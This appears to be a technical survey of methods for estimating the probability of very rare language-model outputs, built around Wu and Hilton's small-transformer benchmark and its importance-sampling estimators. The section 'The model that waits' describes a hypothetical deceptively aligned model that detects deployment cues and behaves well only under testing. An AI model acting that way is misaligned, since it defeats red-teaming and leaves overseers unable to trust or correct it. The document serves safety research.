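# Testing estimators of very rare language model outputs against brute-force sampling in small transformers

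## The problem of outputs too rare to sample

Low-probability estimation is the task of working out how often a machine learning model will show a defined behaviour that is too rare to count. Running a model many times and counting works for a mistake that occurs once in a hundred runs but is impractical for one that occurs once in a billion, so researchers have built methods that estimate such rates indirectly, for instance from a model's internal values. These methods are hard to check because the true rates are normally too low to measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, got round this by using language models so small that brute-force sampling could measure the true rates. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

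### The quantity to estimate

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Chat products usually turn the logits into probabilities and draw the next token at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Wu and Hilton instead use argmax decoding, which always outputs the token with the largest logit. This makes the model a fixed function M, so the same input x always gives the same output M(x).

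All the randomness therefore has to come from the input. An input distribution D is a formal recipe for producing random inputs. One of the eight in the benchmark draws tokens independently, with the frequencies they have in Python code, and ends every string with a colon. The last ingredient is a target token t, the one output whose probability is in question. Hilton, in *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, uses "tree" as his example. The problem is to estimate

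Pr[M(x) = t], for x drawn from D,

which is the same as the probability that the logit of t exceeds the logit of every other token. In words: of all the strings that D can produce, weighted by how likely D is to produce them, what share leads the model to output "tree" next? There is nothing vague about this number, since M and D are both fully specified. Adding it up string by string is out of the question, though. Thirty tokens with only a hundred options at each position already give 10^60 strings.

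More generally, "the output is t" can be replaced with any yes-or-no property C of the output, so that the quantity to estimate becomes Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. This can include properties that start as informal descriptions. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest formally defining "the model writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs.

### Why counting fails

Naive sampling means running the model on n random inputs and counting how often the target appears. If the true probability is p, each input misses with probability 1 − p and all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the target at all is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Wu and Hilton gave each of their estimators a budget of 2^16 model calls, or 65,536, and spent 2^32 calls, about 4.3 billion, on measuring the answers. The formula gives these chances of at least one hit:

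| True probability p | With 65,536 inputs | With 4.3 billion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 48% | practically 100% |
| 10^-7 | 0.65% | practically 100% |
| 10^-9 | 0.0066% | 99% |
| 10^-10 | 0.00066% | 35% |
| 10^-20 | 7 in 10^16 | 4 in 10^11 |

The benchmark's target probabilities lie between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Wu and Hilton write that naive sampling with the small budget would "almost never" give a positive estimate in that range. This is clearly true from 10^-7 downwards but slightly overstated near 10^-5, where the chance of a hit is close to even.

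So the usual result is a count of zero, which gives only an upper bound on p. If p were above roughly 3/n, n misses in a row would have less than a 5% chance. After 65,536 misses, one can be fairly confident that p is below about 5 in 100,000, but not how far below. Wu and Hilton give the example of 10^-10 and 10^-20. The probability of 65,536 misses is 0.999993 if p is 10^-10 and practically 1 if p is 10^-20, so the misses give almost no reason to prefer one value to the other, although they differ by a factor of ten billion. In his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) says that a test on n random inputs reveals next to nothing about behaviours much rarer than 1/n.

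A precise estimate takes more than one or two hits, because the relative error of a count is about one over the square root of the number of hits. Getting within 10% takes about a hundred hits, or about 100/p runs for an output of probability p. If p is 10^-9, that is a hundred billion runs.

### Why anyone wants the number

Very rare outputs matter partly because people use language models so much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that people query models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour with probability 10^-9 per query happens about once a day, but a test of 100,000 queries would have only a one in ten thousand chance of producing it. Wu and Hilton argue that when a behaviour is so harmful that it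 must not happen even once, developers cannot rely on training to make it rare enough, because a widely used system may run on many more inputs than it saw in training.

Hilton puts more weight on a different reason, distribution shift. The probability depends on the input distribution D as well as the model, so it can rise steeply when the inputs change. Jailbreaks are a familiar example. Prompts that get a model past its safeguards are a tiny share of ordinary text, but a much larger share of what people type once they start sharing the jailbreak.

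A listener at Hilton's talk asked why a probability measured on ordinary inputs should tell us about hostile ones, if the worry is that inputs will change. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since someone has to imagine plausible situations in which the model might misbehave. He said an estimator makes this easier because one only has to write down a distribution that includes such a situation somewhere. He was not sure that this fully answered the question, and it doesn't quite, because the estimate's relevance to hostile inputs still depends heavily on the choice of D.

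### The model that waits

The most developed argument for this research is in Mark Xu's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, September 2024). It concerns a model that behaves well until it detects that it is in real use. Xu imagines an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its developers want it never to suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm. They can run a catastrophe detector C, which flags such actions, during training but not on every output afterwards. They need to know the probability that C flags M(x) when x is drawn from the input distribution D.

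The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and the developers train the model on whatever the team finds. This depends on the team finding such inputs, which may be hard if the model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it is malign but pretends to be benign. Wu describes a policy such a model might follow. It checks each input for clues, such as the dates on newspaper headlines, and behaves well if the input could plausibly have come up in training. Otherwise it pursues its own goals. In Hilton's version, the model checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet. To catch it, a red team would have to fake convincing evidence that the year is 2032, and a capable model might well detect inconsistencies in doctored newspapers.

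Xu treats the red team as a random process D that produces inputs, and asks how likely D is to make the model mistake a test for the real thing. The red team then doesn't have to produce a successful forgery. The probability is presumably above zero, because even a model that is good at recognizing tests will sometimes be wrong, but if it is one in 10^12, no red team will see it happen in practice. A benign assistant given the same inputs should have a far lower probability of taking a catastrophic action, because such an action is too complicated to happen by accident. An estimate of the probability could therefore distinguish the two systems, and even a crude one could be enough. An error of a factor of a thousand does no harm if the two probabilities differ by a factor of a trillion.

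A footnote adds a variant in which the model cannot recognise deployment and misbehaves at random with a small constant probability on each input. If that probability is 10^-8 and the model processes a million inputs in training and ten billion in deployment, the chance of any misbehaviour during training is 1%, and the expected number of catastrophes in deployment is a hundred.

The argument depends on several conditions, and Xu acknowledges most of them. Nobody yet knows how to build the detector. One that often misses harmful actions would still work, since the deceptive model would keep a higher score than the benign one. But if the detector can never catch certain harmful actions, and the model knows which they are, the deceptive model will go undetected. A benign model may also occasionally produce something harmless that triggers the detector, and if it does so more often than a deceptive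 model acts harmfully, these false alarms will hide the difference between the two. The choice of inputs matters too, because a deceptive model might wait for an event that it foresees and the red team does not, such as the solution of a particular cryptographic puzzle. D might then contain no triggering input at all, and a perfect estimator would correctly return zero. This last problem looks the most serious, because better estimation won't solve it unless D improves as well. Xu hopes to build what the AI system knows about its future inputs into the estimate, but this remains a research aim.

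One way to estimate the probability of an output too rare to sample is to use the structure of the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take around 10^18 samples, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. Real networks will not divide so neatly into independent conditions, and an estimator that wrongly assumes independence can be badly wrong, which is another reason to check such estimators.

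### Why the test models are small

An estimated probability of 10^-12 is hard to disprove by ordinary sampling. A million samples without the output are consistent with that estimate, but also with 10^-8 or zero. To find out whether an estimator is trustworthy, researchers have to test it where the true probability is already known, which for rare outputs means drawing an enormous sample at least once.

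Wu and Hilton chose transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. These are small enough to run on 2^32 random inputs for every combination of model and input distribution. Targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 are mostly too rare to appear in the 65,536 calls an estimator is allowed, but they do appear in the larger sample, so each estimate can be compared with a measured frequency. Hilton says that this was feasible only because it was a toy situation. Parulekar and Liu (2026) remark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for a realistic deployment, naive sampling cannot supply the true probabilities of rare tokens, which are the very quantities to be estimated.

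The drawback is that nothing in the benchmark resembles a catastrophe. "Tree" is a harmless word, and the small models have no hidden behavior. The experiments test one step in Xu's argument, estimating a probability once the model, distribution and event have been specified.

### Earlier and later work

Researchers were checking rare-event estimators against brute force before the work on language models began. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates how probable it is that a network violates some property under a stated distribution of inputs. It builds on formal verification, which determines whether any input at all can cause a violation. Its method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it draws 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 that come closest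 to a violation. It copies these back up to 10,000, shifts each copy at random, and keeps the closest tenth again, repeating until it reaches actual violations. Six such rounds correspond to a probability of about one in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough for formal verification to establish that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Ten billion random samples found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random sampling. The two methods' estimates agreed where violations were common enough to count, both on this network and on image classifiers with up to about two million parameters. For the eight rarest properties, verification showed that violations existed,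 but no independent measurement confirmed the reported probabilities.

This kind of splitting is harder to apply to text than to images or car trajectories, because a word can't be shifted slightly the way a pixel can. It also still has to find inputs that trigger the event, which ARC hoped to avoid. Wu and Hilton's paper, released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR 2025, extended the problem to language models and introduced four new estimators. Two search for triggering inputs, and two extrapolate from the model's internal values. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reused the paper's benchmark. They applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal values instead of the input, introduced their own scoring rule, and got a different ranking.

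## How the reference probabilities were computed

Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running three small transformers on billions of random inputs and counting how often each output appeared. Parulekar and Liu later reused these estimates, so any error in them affects both papers.

### Models and inputs

The three transformers are tiny, with one, two and four layers, and come from TransformerLens, a software library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom. According to Wu's thesis, each has a width of 512, meaning that it represents every token internally as a list of 512 numbers. They were trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, and CodeParrot, a collection of code. Hilton put their size at roughly a million parameters. This can't include the final matrix that turns the 512 numbers into logits, which has about 24.7 million entries because the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens.

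Wu and Hilton paired each model with the same eight input distributions, which makes 24 combinations.

| Name | What the random inputs contain | Role |
|---|---|---|
| hex | Hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f) | Development |
| camel | Python tokens in CamelCase, starting with a capital letter | Development |
| colon | Python tokens, with a colon at the end | Development |
| if | Python tokens, with "if" at the start | Development |
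| caps | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation | Test |
| english | English words and punctuation | Test |
| spanish | Spanish words and word fragments | Test |
| icl | A repeated pattern for the model to continue, such as "A for" and a random word | Test |

One hex input begins "aa5acbf6aad46881". One english input includes "is invent School not found from cm an in one", which is ungrammatical because the recipe picks each word without regard to its neighbours.

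In all eight distributions, the token at each position is drawn independently from that position's own list of possible tokens and their probabilities. A fixed token, such as the final colon, is a position with one option. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a short account of the project, all inputs from one distribution therefore have the same number of tokens. ARC calls independence a restrictive choice, but one of the estimators cannot be defined without it, and it makes another much easier to run. Hilton described independence as the simple first thing to try.

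### Counting the outputs

For each combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 (about 4.29 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token had the largest logit. A token's reference probability is its count divided by 2^32. For example, if "tree" had the largest logit 430 times, its reference probability would be about 10^-7.

The 24 combinations together required about 10^11 forward passes, which would take about twelve days on a machine that could process 100,000 inputs a second.

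A single run measures the probability of every token in the vocabulary, because each forward pass adds one to some token's tally. Measuring one token therefore takes as many passes as measuring all 48,262. Divided among 256 targets, the run's four billion passes come to 2^24, or about 17 million, per target. This is 256 times the number Wu and Hilton allowed an estimator for one target, a much smaller gap than if all four billion passes were counted against each target.

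The procedure samples 2^32 inputs and doesn't enumerate all the possible ones. The models' vocabulary allows about 2.3 billion two-token strings, so 2^32 passes would be enough to try them all. But there are about 10^14 three-token strings, and the benchmark's inputs are much longer. The 2^32 inputs are therefore a tiny fraction of what most of the distributions can produce.

The "ground truth" in both papers is itself an estimate, as Parulekar and Liu point out, because most possible inputs went untested. The measurements are still useful, because the accuracy of a count depends on how many hits it contains and hardly at all on how many inputs went untested. An opinion poll can likewise be accurate without questioning most of the population.

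### Choosing the targets

Wu and Hilton then kept the tokens whose reference probability lay between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and picked 256 of them at random for each combination. On hex, only 159 tokens qualified with the two-layer model and 135 with the four-layer model, probably because a model given only hexadecimal characters has few plausible continuations and so spreads its outputs over fewer tokens. The benchmark therefore has 5,926 targets instead of 6,144.

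Parulekar and Liu sort the targets by reference count, the number of times each appeared among the 2^32 inputs. The following breakdown adds up their figures for the three models.

| Reference count | Reference probability | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1.2×10^-9 to 4.4×10^-9 | 1,310 |
| 20 to 49 | 4.7×10^-9 to 1.1×10^-8 | 718 |
| 50 to 199 | 1.2×10^-8 to 4.6×10^-8 | 977 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 4.7×10^-8 to 4.7×10^-7 | 1,382 |
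| 2,000 or more | 4.7×10^-7 to 10^-5 | 1,539 |

The lowest count is five because four hits in 2^32 inputs is a rate of 0.93×10^-9, just under the limit. More than a fifth of the targets appeared fewer than twenty times.

While developing their estimators, Wu and Hilton ran them on only four of the eight distributions (hex, camel, colon and if). They settled the methods before trying them on the other four (caps, english, spanish and icl). This guards against overfitting, where researchers adjust a method until it suits particular cases and then mistake the result for general accuracy. The first four distributions are code or character strings and the last four are closer to prose, so the test is somewhat harder than a random split would be. The split doesn't test for overfitting to the models, because the same three transformers appear in both groups.

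Parulekar and Liu used the same division when developing their own estimator. The division probably protects them a little less, because Wu and Hilton had already published results for all eight distributions.

### The budget for an estimate

The budget of 65,536 model calls applies to each target separately. The methods still need different amounts of computation, since some calls also require gradients and some methods do extra work afterwards. Wu explains in his thesis that the budget had to be below 10^5, so that naive sampling would almost never produce even the most common targets, but large enough for Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), one of the new estimators, to work across the whole range. QLD recombines n real samples into n^2 artificial ones, so 65,536 samples yield 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, which is more than 10^9 and equal to the number of real samples in the reference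 run.

Naive sampling has a nearly even chance of hitting a target with probability 10^-5 but a 6% chance at 10^-6, and few targets are near the top of the range. If the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band of the table above, naive sampling would hit roughly 5% of them at least once, almost all in the band with 2,000 or more reference hits.

With 65,536 samples, the smallest nonzero estimate naive sampling can give is 1/65,536, or about 1.5×10^-5. This is higher than the probability of any target in the benchmark, so every estimate is either zero or too high, and the method can barely distinguish between targets.

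The budget puts naive sampling at one disadvantage. Wu and Hilton give each target its own 65,536 calls, but naive sampling can reuse the same inputs for every target. Pooling the budgets of 256 targets would give it about 17 million inputs, enough for an 81% chance of seeing a token with probability 10^-7 and a 15% chance at 10^-8. Separate budgets make sense for estimating the probability of one particular catastrophe, which is the case that interests ARC. For a survey of many rare outputs, naive sampling would compare better with the other methods than it does in the benchmark.

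### How noisy the reference values are

Suppose a token has true probability q and the reference run uses M = 2^32 inputs. The count K then follows a binomial distribution with an average of Mq, which for events this rare is almost identical to the simpler Poisson distribution. Since the relative error of a count is about one over the square root of the number of hits, the reference probability has

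relative error ≈ 1/√(Mq).

| True probability q | Expected hits Mq | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 4.3 | 48% |
| 10^-8 | 43 | 15% |
| 10^-7 | 430 | 4.8% |
| 10^-6 | 4,300 | 1.5% |
| 10^-5 | 43,000 | 0.5% |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so reducing it from 48% to 4.8% for a probability of 10^-9 would take a hundred times as many inputs, or about 10^13 forward passes for all 24 combinations.

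For the rarest tokens, a single percentage understates the uncertainty in each reference probability. A token that appeared exactly five times has a reference probability of 1.2×10^-9, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 4×10^-10 to 2.7×10^-9. The upper end is about seven times the lower.

How serious this is depends on the size of the estimators' own errors. Parulekar and Liu compare estimates with reference values on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. For a token with five hits, the standard deviation of the reference value is about 0.19 units, or a factor of 1.6. The errors of QLD and of their own estimator typically vary between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 units, or a factor of four to over a thousand. The noise in the reference values is too small to explain errors that large. It could still matter when two methods score about the same,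 or when a scoring rule gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

### Tokens that qualify by luck

Wu and Hilton could only apply the limit of 10^-9 to measured probabilities, since the true ones are unknown. This lets in some tokens that are really rarer than the limit. Take one with a true probability of 5×10^-10. Its expected count is Mq = 2.15, and it needs at least five hits to qualify. With λ for the expected count, the Poisson distribution gives

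Pr(K ≥ 5) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) ≈ 6.7%.

So the token has about a one in fifteen chance of getting into the pool of possible targets. If it does, its reference probability is at least 1.16×10^-9, more than twice the true value. An estimator that returned the correct value, 5×10^-10, would then be penalized for underestimating. Noise can also keep more probable tokens out of the pool. A token with a true probability of 2×10^-9 has a 7% chance of being left out because it gets four hits or fewer, and one at exactly 10^-9 is more likely than not to be left out.

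The number of tokens that qualify by luck depends on how many lie just below the limit. Nobody has measured that, but it can be roughly estimated from the counts above the limit. There are about 1,150 targets for each factor of ten in probability in the band with 2,000 or more hits, and about 2,000 in the lowest band, so the tokens are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If an even spread continues below 10^-9, about 43% of the tokens counted exactly five times have true probabilities below the limit. For the whole band from 5 to 19 hits, the share is about 11%, or around 150 targets. The true number is probably a little higher, because the tokens seem to get denser towards the rare end.

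These figures matter less for averages over many targets. Under the same assumption, the typical token counted five times has a reference probability only about 7% too high, because some tokens with that count have true probabilities well above the measured one, and they offset most of the overstatement from those below. The selection effect is mainly a reason to be cautious about interpreting a single point at the rare end of a scatter plot.

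A second, independent run of 2^32 inputs would remove the bias. Researchers could choose the targets by their counts in the first run and take the reference probabilities from the second, since chance overcounts in the first run would not carry over. This would double the computation, and some targets would have no hits in the second run. A token with true probability 5×10^-10 would have a 12% chance of getting no hits, which would give it a reference value of zero, and a score based on ratios can't use a zero.

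Parulekar and Liu took the easier course of repeating their main comparisons without the targets that had the fewest hits. Requiring at least 20 hits limits the relative error to about 22% and leaves 4,616 targets, and requiring 50 limits it to about 14% and leaves 3,898. The remaining reference values are more reliable, but the smallest is about 5×10^-9 with the first filter and 1.2×10^-8 with the second, so the filters remove much of the range for which anyone would want an estimator.

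## Estimators that search for triggering inputs

In naive sampling, nearly all model calls use inputs that don't produce the target. Two of Wu and Hilton's four estimators use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that produces the target more often and then corrects the count for the change in distribution.

### Sampling from the wrong distribution on purpose

Let p(x) be the probability that the input distribution D produces the input x. The probability to estimate, P, is the sum of p(x) over every input that makes the model output the target t. Now take a second distribution q, which must give some probability to every input in that sum. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

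P = Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t],

where 1[M(x) = t] is one if the model outputs the target and zero otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over inputs from q. An estimator can therefore draw n inputs from q, add up p(x)/q(x) for those that hit the target, and divide by n. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. If q produces an input a thousand times as often as D does, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly P.

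Suppose inputs consist of three words, each position has a hundred equally likely options, and the model outputs the target only after "oak oak oak". Then P is one in a million, and naive sampling needs about a hundred million inputs to collect a hundred hits. Now suppose q assigns "oak" a probability of 0.5 at each position and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 words. On average, one input in eight drawn from q is a hit, and each hit has a weight of (0.01/0.5)^3 = 8×10^-6. A sample of 800 inputs then contains about a hundred hits, which gives an estimate of 100 × 8×10^-6 / 800 = 10^-6, with a relative error of about 9%.

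The saving depends on q covering all the ways of reaching the target. If "elm elm elm" also triggers it, P is two in a million, but this q produces that input only about once in 7.8 million inputs. Nearly every run of 800 inputs will miss it and give an estimate near 10^-6, half the true value. About one run in ten thousand will include it, with a weight of 7.8, and give an estimate nearly five thousand times too high. The average over all runs is still correct, but someone with a single run cannot tell that anything is missing.

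Hilton describes this failure as focusing on a tiny subset of the triggering inputs, which produces enormous weights and adds variance. He says the ideal is roughly to raise the probability of all triggering inputs by the same factor and lower that of the rest. In the extreme case, q produces only triggering inputs, in their original proportions. Every sample then has weight P, so a single sample gives P exactly. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing P, so practical methods must approximate it.

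### Tilting by a score

Both of Wu and Hilton's search methods use a score s(x), intended to be high for inputs that favour the target, and set

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z.

The temperature T controls how strongly the scores count, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Wu notes that T is unrelated to the temperature at which a language model generates text, which is zero throughout the benchmark. Because the formula multiplies by p(x), inputs that D cannot produce still have probability zero, so an input from the colon distribution, for example, still ends in a colon.

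The exponential form is the best compromise between two aims. According to ARC, this q maximises

E_q[s(x)] − T · KL(q‖p),

where E_q is an average over inputs from q, and KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the same inputs. To see this, call the tilted distribution q*. Since s(x) = T·log(q*(x)/p(x)) + T·log Z, the expression equals T·log Z − T·KL(q‖q*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at q = q*. The compromise suits importance sampling, because high scores should bring hits while a small divergence from p keeps the weights moderate. A. K. Hartmann uses the same exponential bias to reach the tails of random processes in general, starting with simple yes-or-no trials.

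A simplified case shows how the number of samples needed depends on the temperature T. Suppose that the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the model outputs the target whenever the score is at least 6σ above the mean, which has a probability P of about one in a billion. Tilting raises the mean by σ²/T and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A relative error of 10% then takes 100·(e^(θ²)·Φ(−6 − θ)/P² − 1) samples, where θ = σ/T and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

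| Temperature T | Upward shift of the scores | Share of samples that hit | Samples needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (naive sampling) | 0 | 1 in a billion | 100 billion |
| σ/3 | 3σ | 0.13% | 94,000 |
| σ/6 | 6σ | 50% | 690 |
| σ/9 | 9σ | 99.9% | 57,000 |
| σ/12 | 12σ | practically 100% | 35 billion |

If T is too high, q stays close to p and hits remain rare, while too low a T makes almost every sample a hit but the hits are unrepresentative. At T = σ/12, the samples cluster 12σ above average, but nearly all the true probability lies just above 6σ, where q rarely produces samples. A typical run therefore gives an estimate far too low.

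### ITGIS: one position at a time

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent, as they are in D, and tilts each position's distribution separately. It samples token v at position i with probability proportional to p_i(v)·exp(s_i(v)/T), where p_i(v) is the token's probability under D and s_i(v) estimates how much the token at that position contributes to the target's logit.

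ITGIS computes the scores from gradients. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 48,262 numbers that are all zero except for a one at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient measures how the target logit would respond to small changes in these numbers. One backward pass through the model approximates the effect of substituting every possible token at every position, so ITGIS does not need to try the replacements one by one. The approximation is linear because it assumes the slope at the current input holds for a complete change of token.

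A token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so ITGIS averages the gradient over inputs from q. But q itself depends on the scores, and the method has to refine the two together:

1. Set every score to zero, so that q is the same as p.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current q, and run the model forwards and backwards on each.
3. Compute the batch's estimate of P. The weight of a hit is the product of p_i/q_i over all positions.
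4. Average the 256 gradients and combine them with those of earlier batches in a moving average, where each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
5. Use the result as the new scores, recompute q, and return to step 2.

The moving average smooths out noise but gradually discards old gradients, so the latest ten batches eventually supply about 65% of each score. After 256 batches, which use up the 65,536 calls, the final estimate is the average of the batch estimates. Each batch estimate is unbiased even though q changes, because its weights come from the distribution that produced the batch, which was fixed before the batch began. The average is therefore unbiased too. The first batch is naive sampling with 256 inputs and almost always contributes zero, which lowers the typical result by only 0.4%.

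The weakness of ITGIS is that it treats the tokens separately. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose a hundred words are equally likely at each of these positions. Each word gives the same average logit over the possible words at the other position, so all the scores are equal, the tilt has no effect, and the words still match in about one input in a hundred.

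A lower temperature would not solve the problem. Two independently chosen words always match only if both are fixed to the same word, such as "oak", which excludes 99 of the 100 matching pairs. ITGIS might move towards such a solution by chance, because choosing "oak" more often at one position raises its score at the other. It would then find many hits, but its typical estimate would be 100 times too low.

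### MHIS: a walk through whole inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this problem by scoring whole inputs. Its score is the target logit itself, M_t(x), so that

q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z.

Every matching pair of words now gets its own high score. However, q no longer splits into a separate distribution for each position, and Z is a sum over far too many inputs to compute. MHIS therefore cannot draw from q directly. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that in the long run visits each input in proportion to its probability under q. The walk uses only ratios between values of q, so Z cancels out.

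Each walk starts from an ordinary random input. To take a step from an input x, MHIS picks a random position i and computes the gradient g of the target logit with respect to the token there. It draws a replacement token v with probability proportional to p_i(v)·exp(g_v/T), which gives a proposed input x′. It moves to x′ with probability min(1, r), and otherwise stays at x, where

r = [q(x′) · φ(x|x′)] / [q(x) · φ(x′|x)]

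and φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The φ terms compensate for the fact that the gradient favours some proposals over others. If the target logit always changed exactly as the gradient predicted, r would be one and MHIS would accept every proposal. The rejections thus correct the errors of the linear approximation, which ITGIS has no way of doing.

Wu and Hilton adapted MHIS's proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to modify a prompt until it jailbreaks a model. Because MHIS has to cover the range of triggering inputs in the right proportions, rather than find a single prompt that works, it must sometimes move to an input with a lower score.

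MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel for 3,072 steps each. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each walk (the burn-in) because they still depend on the starting point. This leaves 65,536 samples from 98,304 steps, so MHIS exceeds the nominal budget by 50%. The samples also contain less information than the same number of independent ones, because successive inputs in a walk differ by at most one token.

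To turn the samples into a probability, MHIS needs the importance weight

p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T).

The pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's paper multiplies each hit by exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z, which is q(x)/p(x), but the correct weight is the inverse, p(x)/q(x). With the pseudocode's weight, an input that q makes a thousand times more likely would count as a thousand hits instead of a thousandth of one. Wu's thesis repeats the error. It is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the formula in the accompanying text is correct.

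The weight still contains the unknown Z. One could estimate Z by averaging exp(M_t(x)/T) over ordinary inputs from D, but this would take extra model calls. Wu and Hilton reuse the samples from the walk instead. The average of p(x)/q(x) over q is always one, so Z = 1/E_q[exp(−M_t(x)/T)], and the estimate becomes

P ≈ (sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over all samples).

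This makes MHIS consistent but not strictly unbiased. Its estimate approaches P as the number of samples grows, but for any fixed number its average can differ from P, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. With a single sample, for example, the estimate is one for a hit and zero for a miss, so its average is the hit rate under q, which is much higher than P. Parulekar and Liu write that the search methods can be unbiased in principle. That is true of ITGIS, but MHIS would be unbiased only if Z were known exactly and the walk had settled completely.

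The ratio also creates another risk at very low temperatures. If every sample is a hit, the two sums are equal and the estimate is 1, however rare the target is. The walk must therefore also visit ordinary inputs that miss. Wu writes that the method of estimating Z matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps.

### Choosing the temperature

Wu and Hilton chose a separate temperature for each of the 48 combinations of method, model and input distribution. They tried nine values from 0.2 to 5, spaced by a factor of about 1.5, and kept the one with the lowest loss on 100 random tokens. These tokens had probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, so none were benchmark targets.

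This protects the benchmark from direct overfitting, but the two search methods still use known probabilities from the distribution they are about to be tested on, which an estimator would not normally have. This includes the four distributions that Wu and Hilton had set aside for testing. Outside the benchmark, a developer could do the same only if similar but more common outputs existed. Measuring a probability of 10^-5 to within 10% takes about ten million runs, which is expensive but possible for many models.

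Tuning on easier tokens probably makes T somewhat too high, since rarer targets need a stronger tilt. In the simplified case above, the best temperature for a probability of 10^-4 is about σ/3.7. At that setting, reaching a 10% error on the one-in-a-billion target takes about 13,000 samples instead of 690, still well within the budget. Real scores don't match the simplified case exactly, but the calculation fits Wu's view that more tuning, for instance on rarer tokens, would improve the results moderately.

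The chosen values ranged from 0.67 to 3.34 for MHIS and from 0.30 to 5 for ITGIS. The ITGIS value of 5 was for hexadecimal inputs to the four-layer model. This was the weakest tilt available, which suggests that the scores were of little use for those inputs. ITGIS did only slightly better than a constant guess there.

### When the search finds nothing

Both estimators add up weights over the samples that make the model output the target. If no sample does, the estimate is exactly zero, whatever the temperature or the weights. Parulekar and Liu found that these zeros were frequent for the rarest targets. Wu describes the task as at least as hard as the search in adversarial training, because the methods need actual examples of the behaviour.

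An estimate of zero from a search is harder to interpret than one from naive sampling, which still gives an upper bound on P. Finding no triggering inputs with q gives no such bound without further assumptions, because q may have moved away from them, as it did with the elms.

One reason both methods miss is that they raise the target's logit, while the event requires that logit to be the highest of all tokens. An input that raises the logit of "tree" may raise that of "trees" even more. The search then finds inputs with higher and higher scores, but none that produce the target. Scoring inputs by the target's logit minus the highest other logit would address this, and Parulekar and Liu use such a score in their own estimator.

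Larger models seem to make the search harder. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tested a faster version of MHIS that uses a quick gradient-based check to discard poor proposals before running the model on them. On the one-layer model, it cut running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy. On GPT-2, an older OpenAI model much larger than the benchmark's transformers, both versions gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues speculate that the estimates came out too low because the walks rarely reached the triggering inputs within 65,536 calls. A walk that changes one token at a time could easily fail in this way.

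Hilton says that he and Wu put a lot of effort into making these search methods work, but ARC describes them as relatively simple and says that a more advanced method, Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have performed better. ARC did not try it because its main interest was in methods that don't need to find triggering inputs.

### The link to red-teaming

ARC has that preference because it hopes to train the model to make the estimate smaller. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, with the sampler as the red team. If the search finds no triggering inputs, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to train on.

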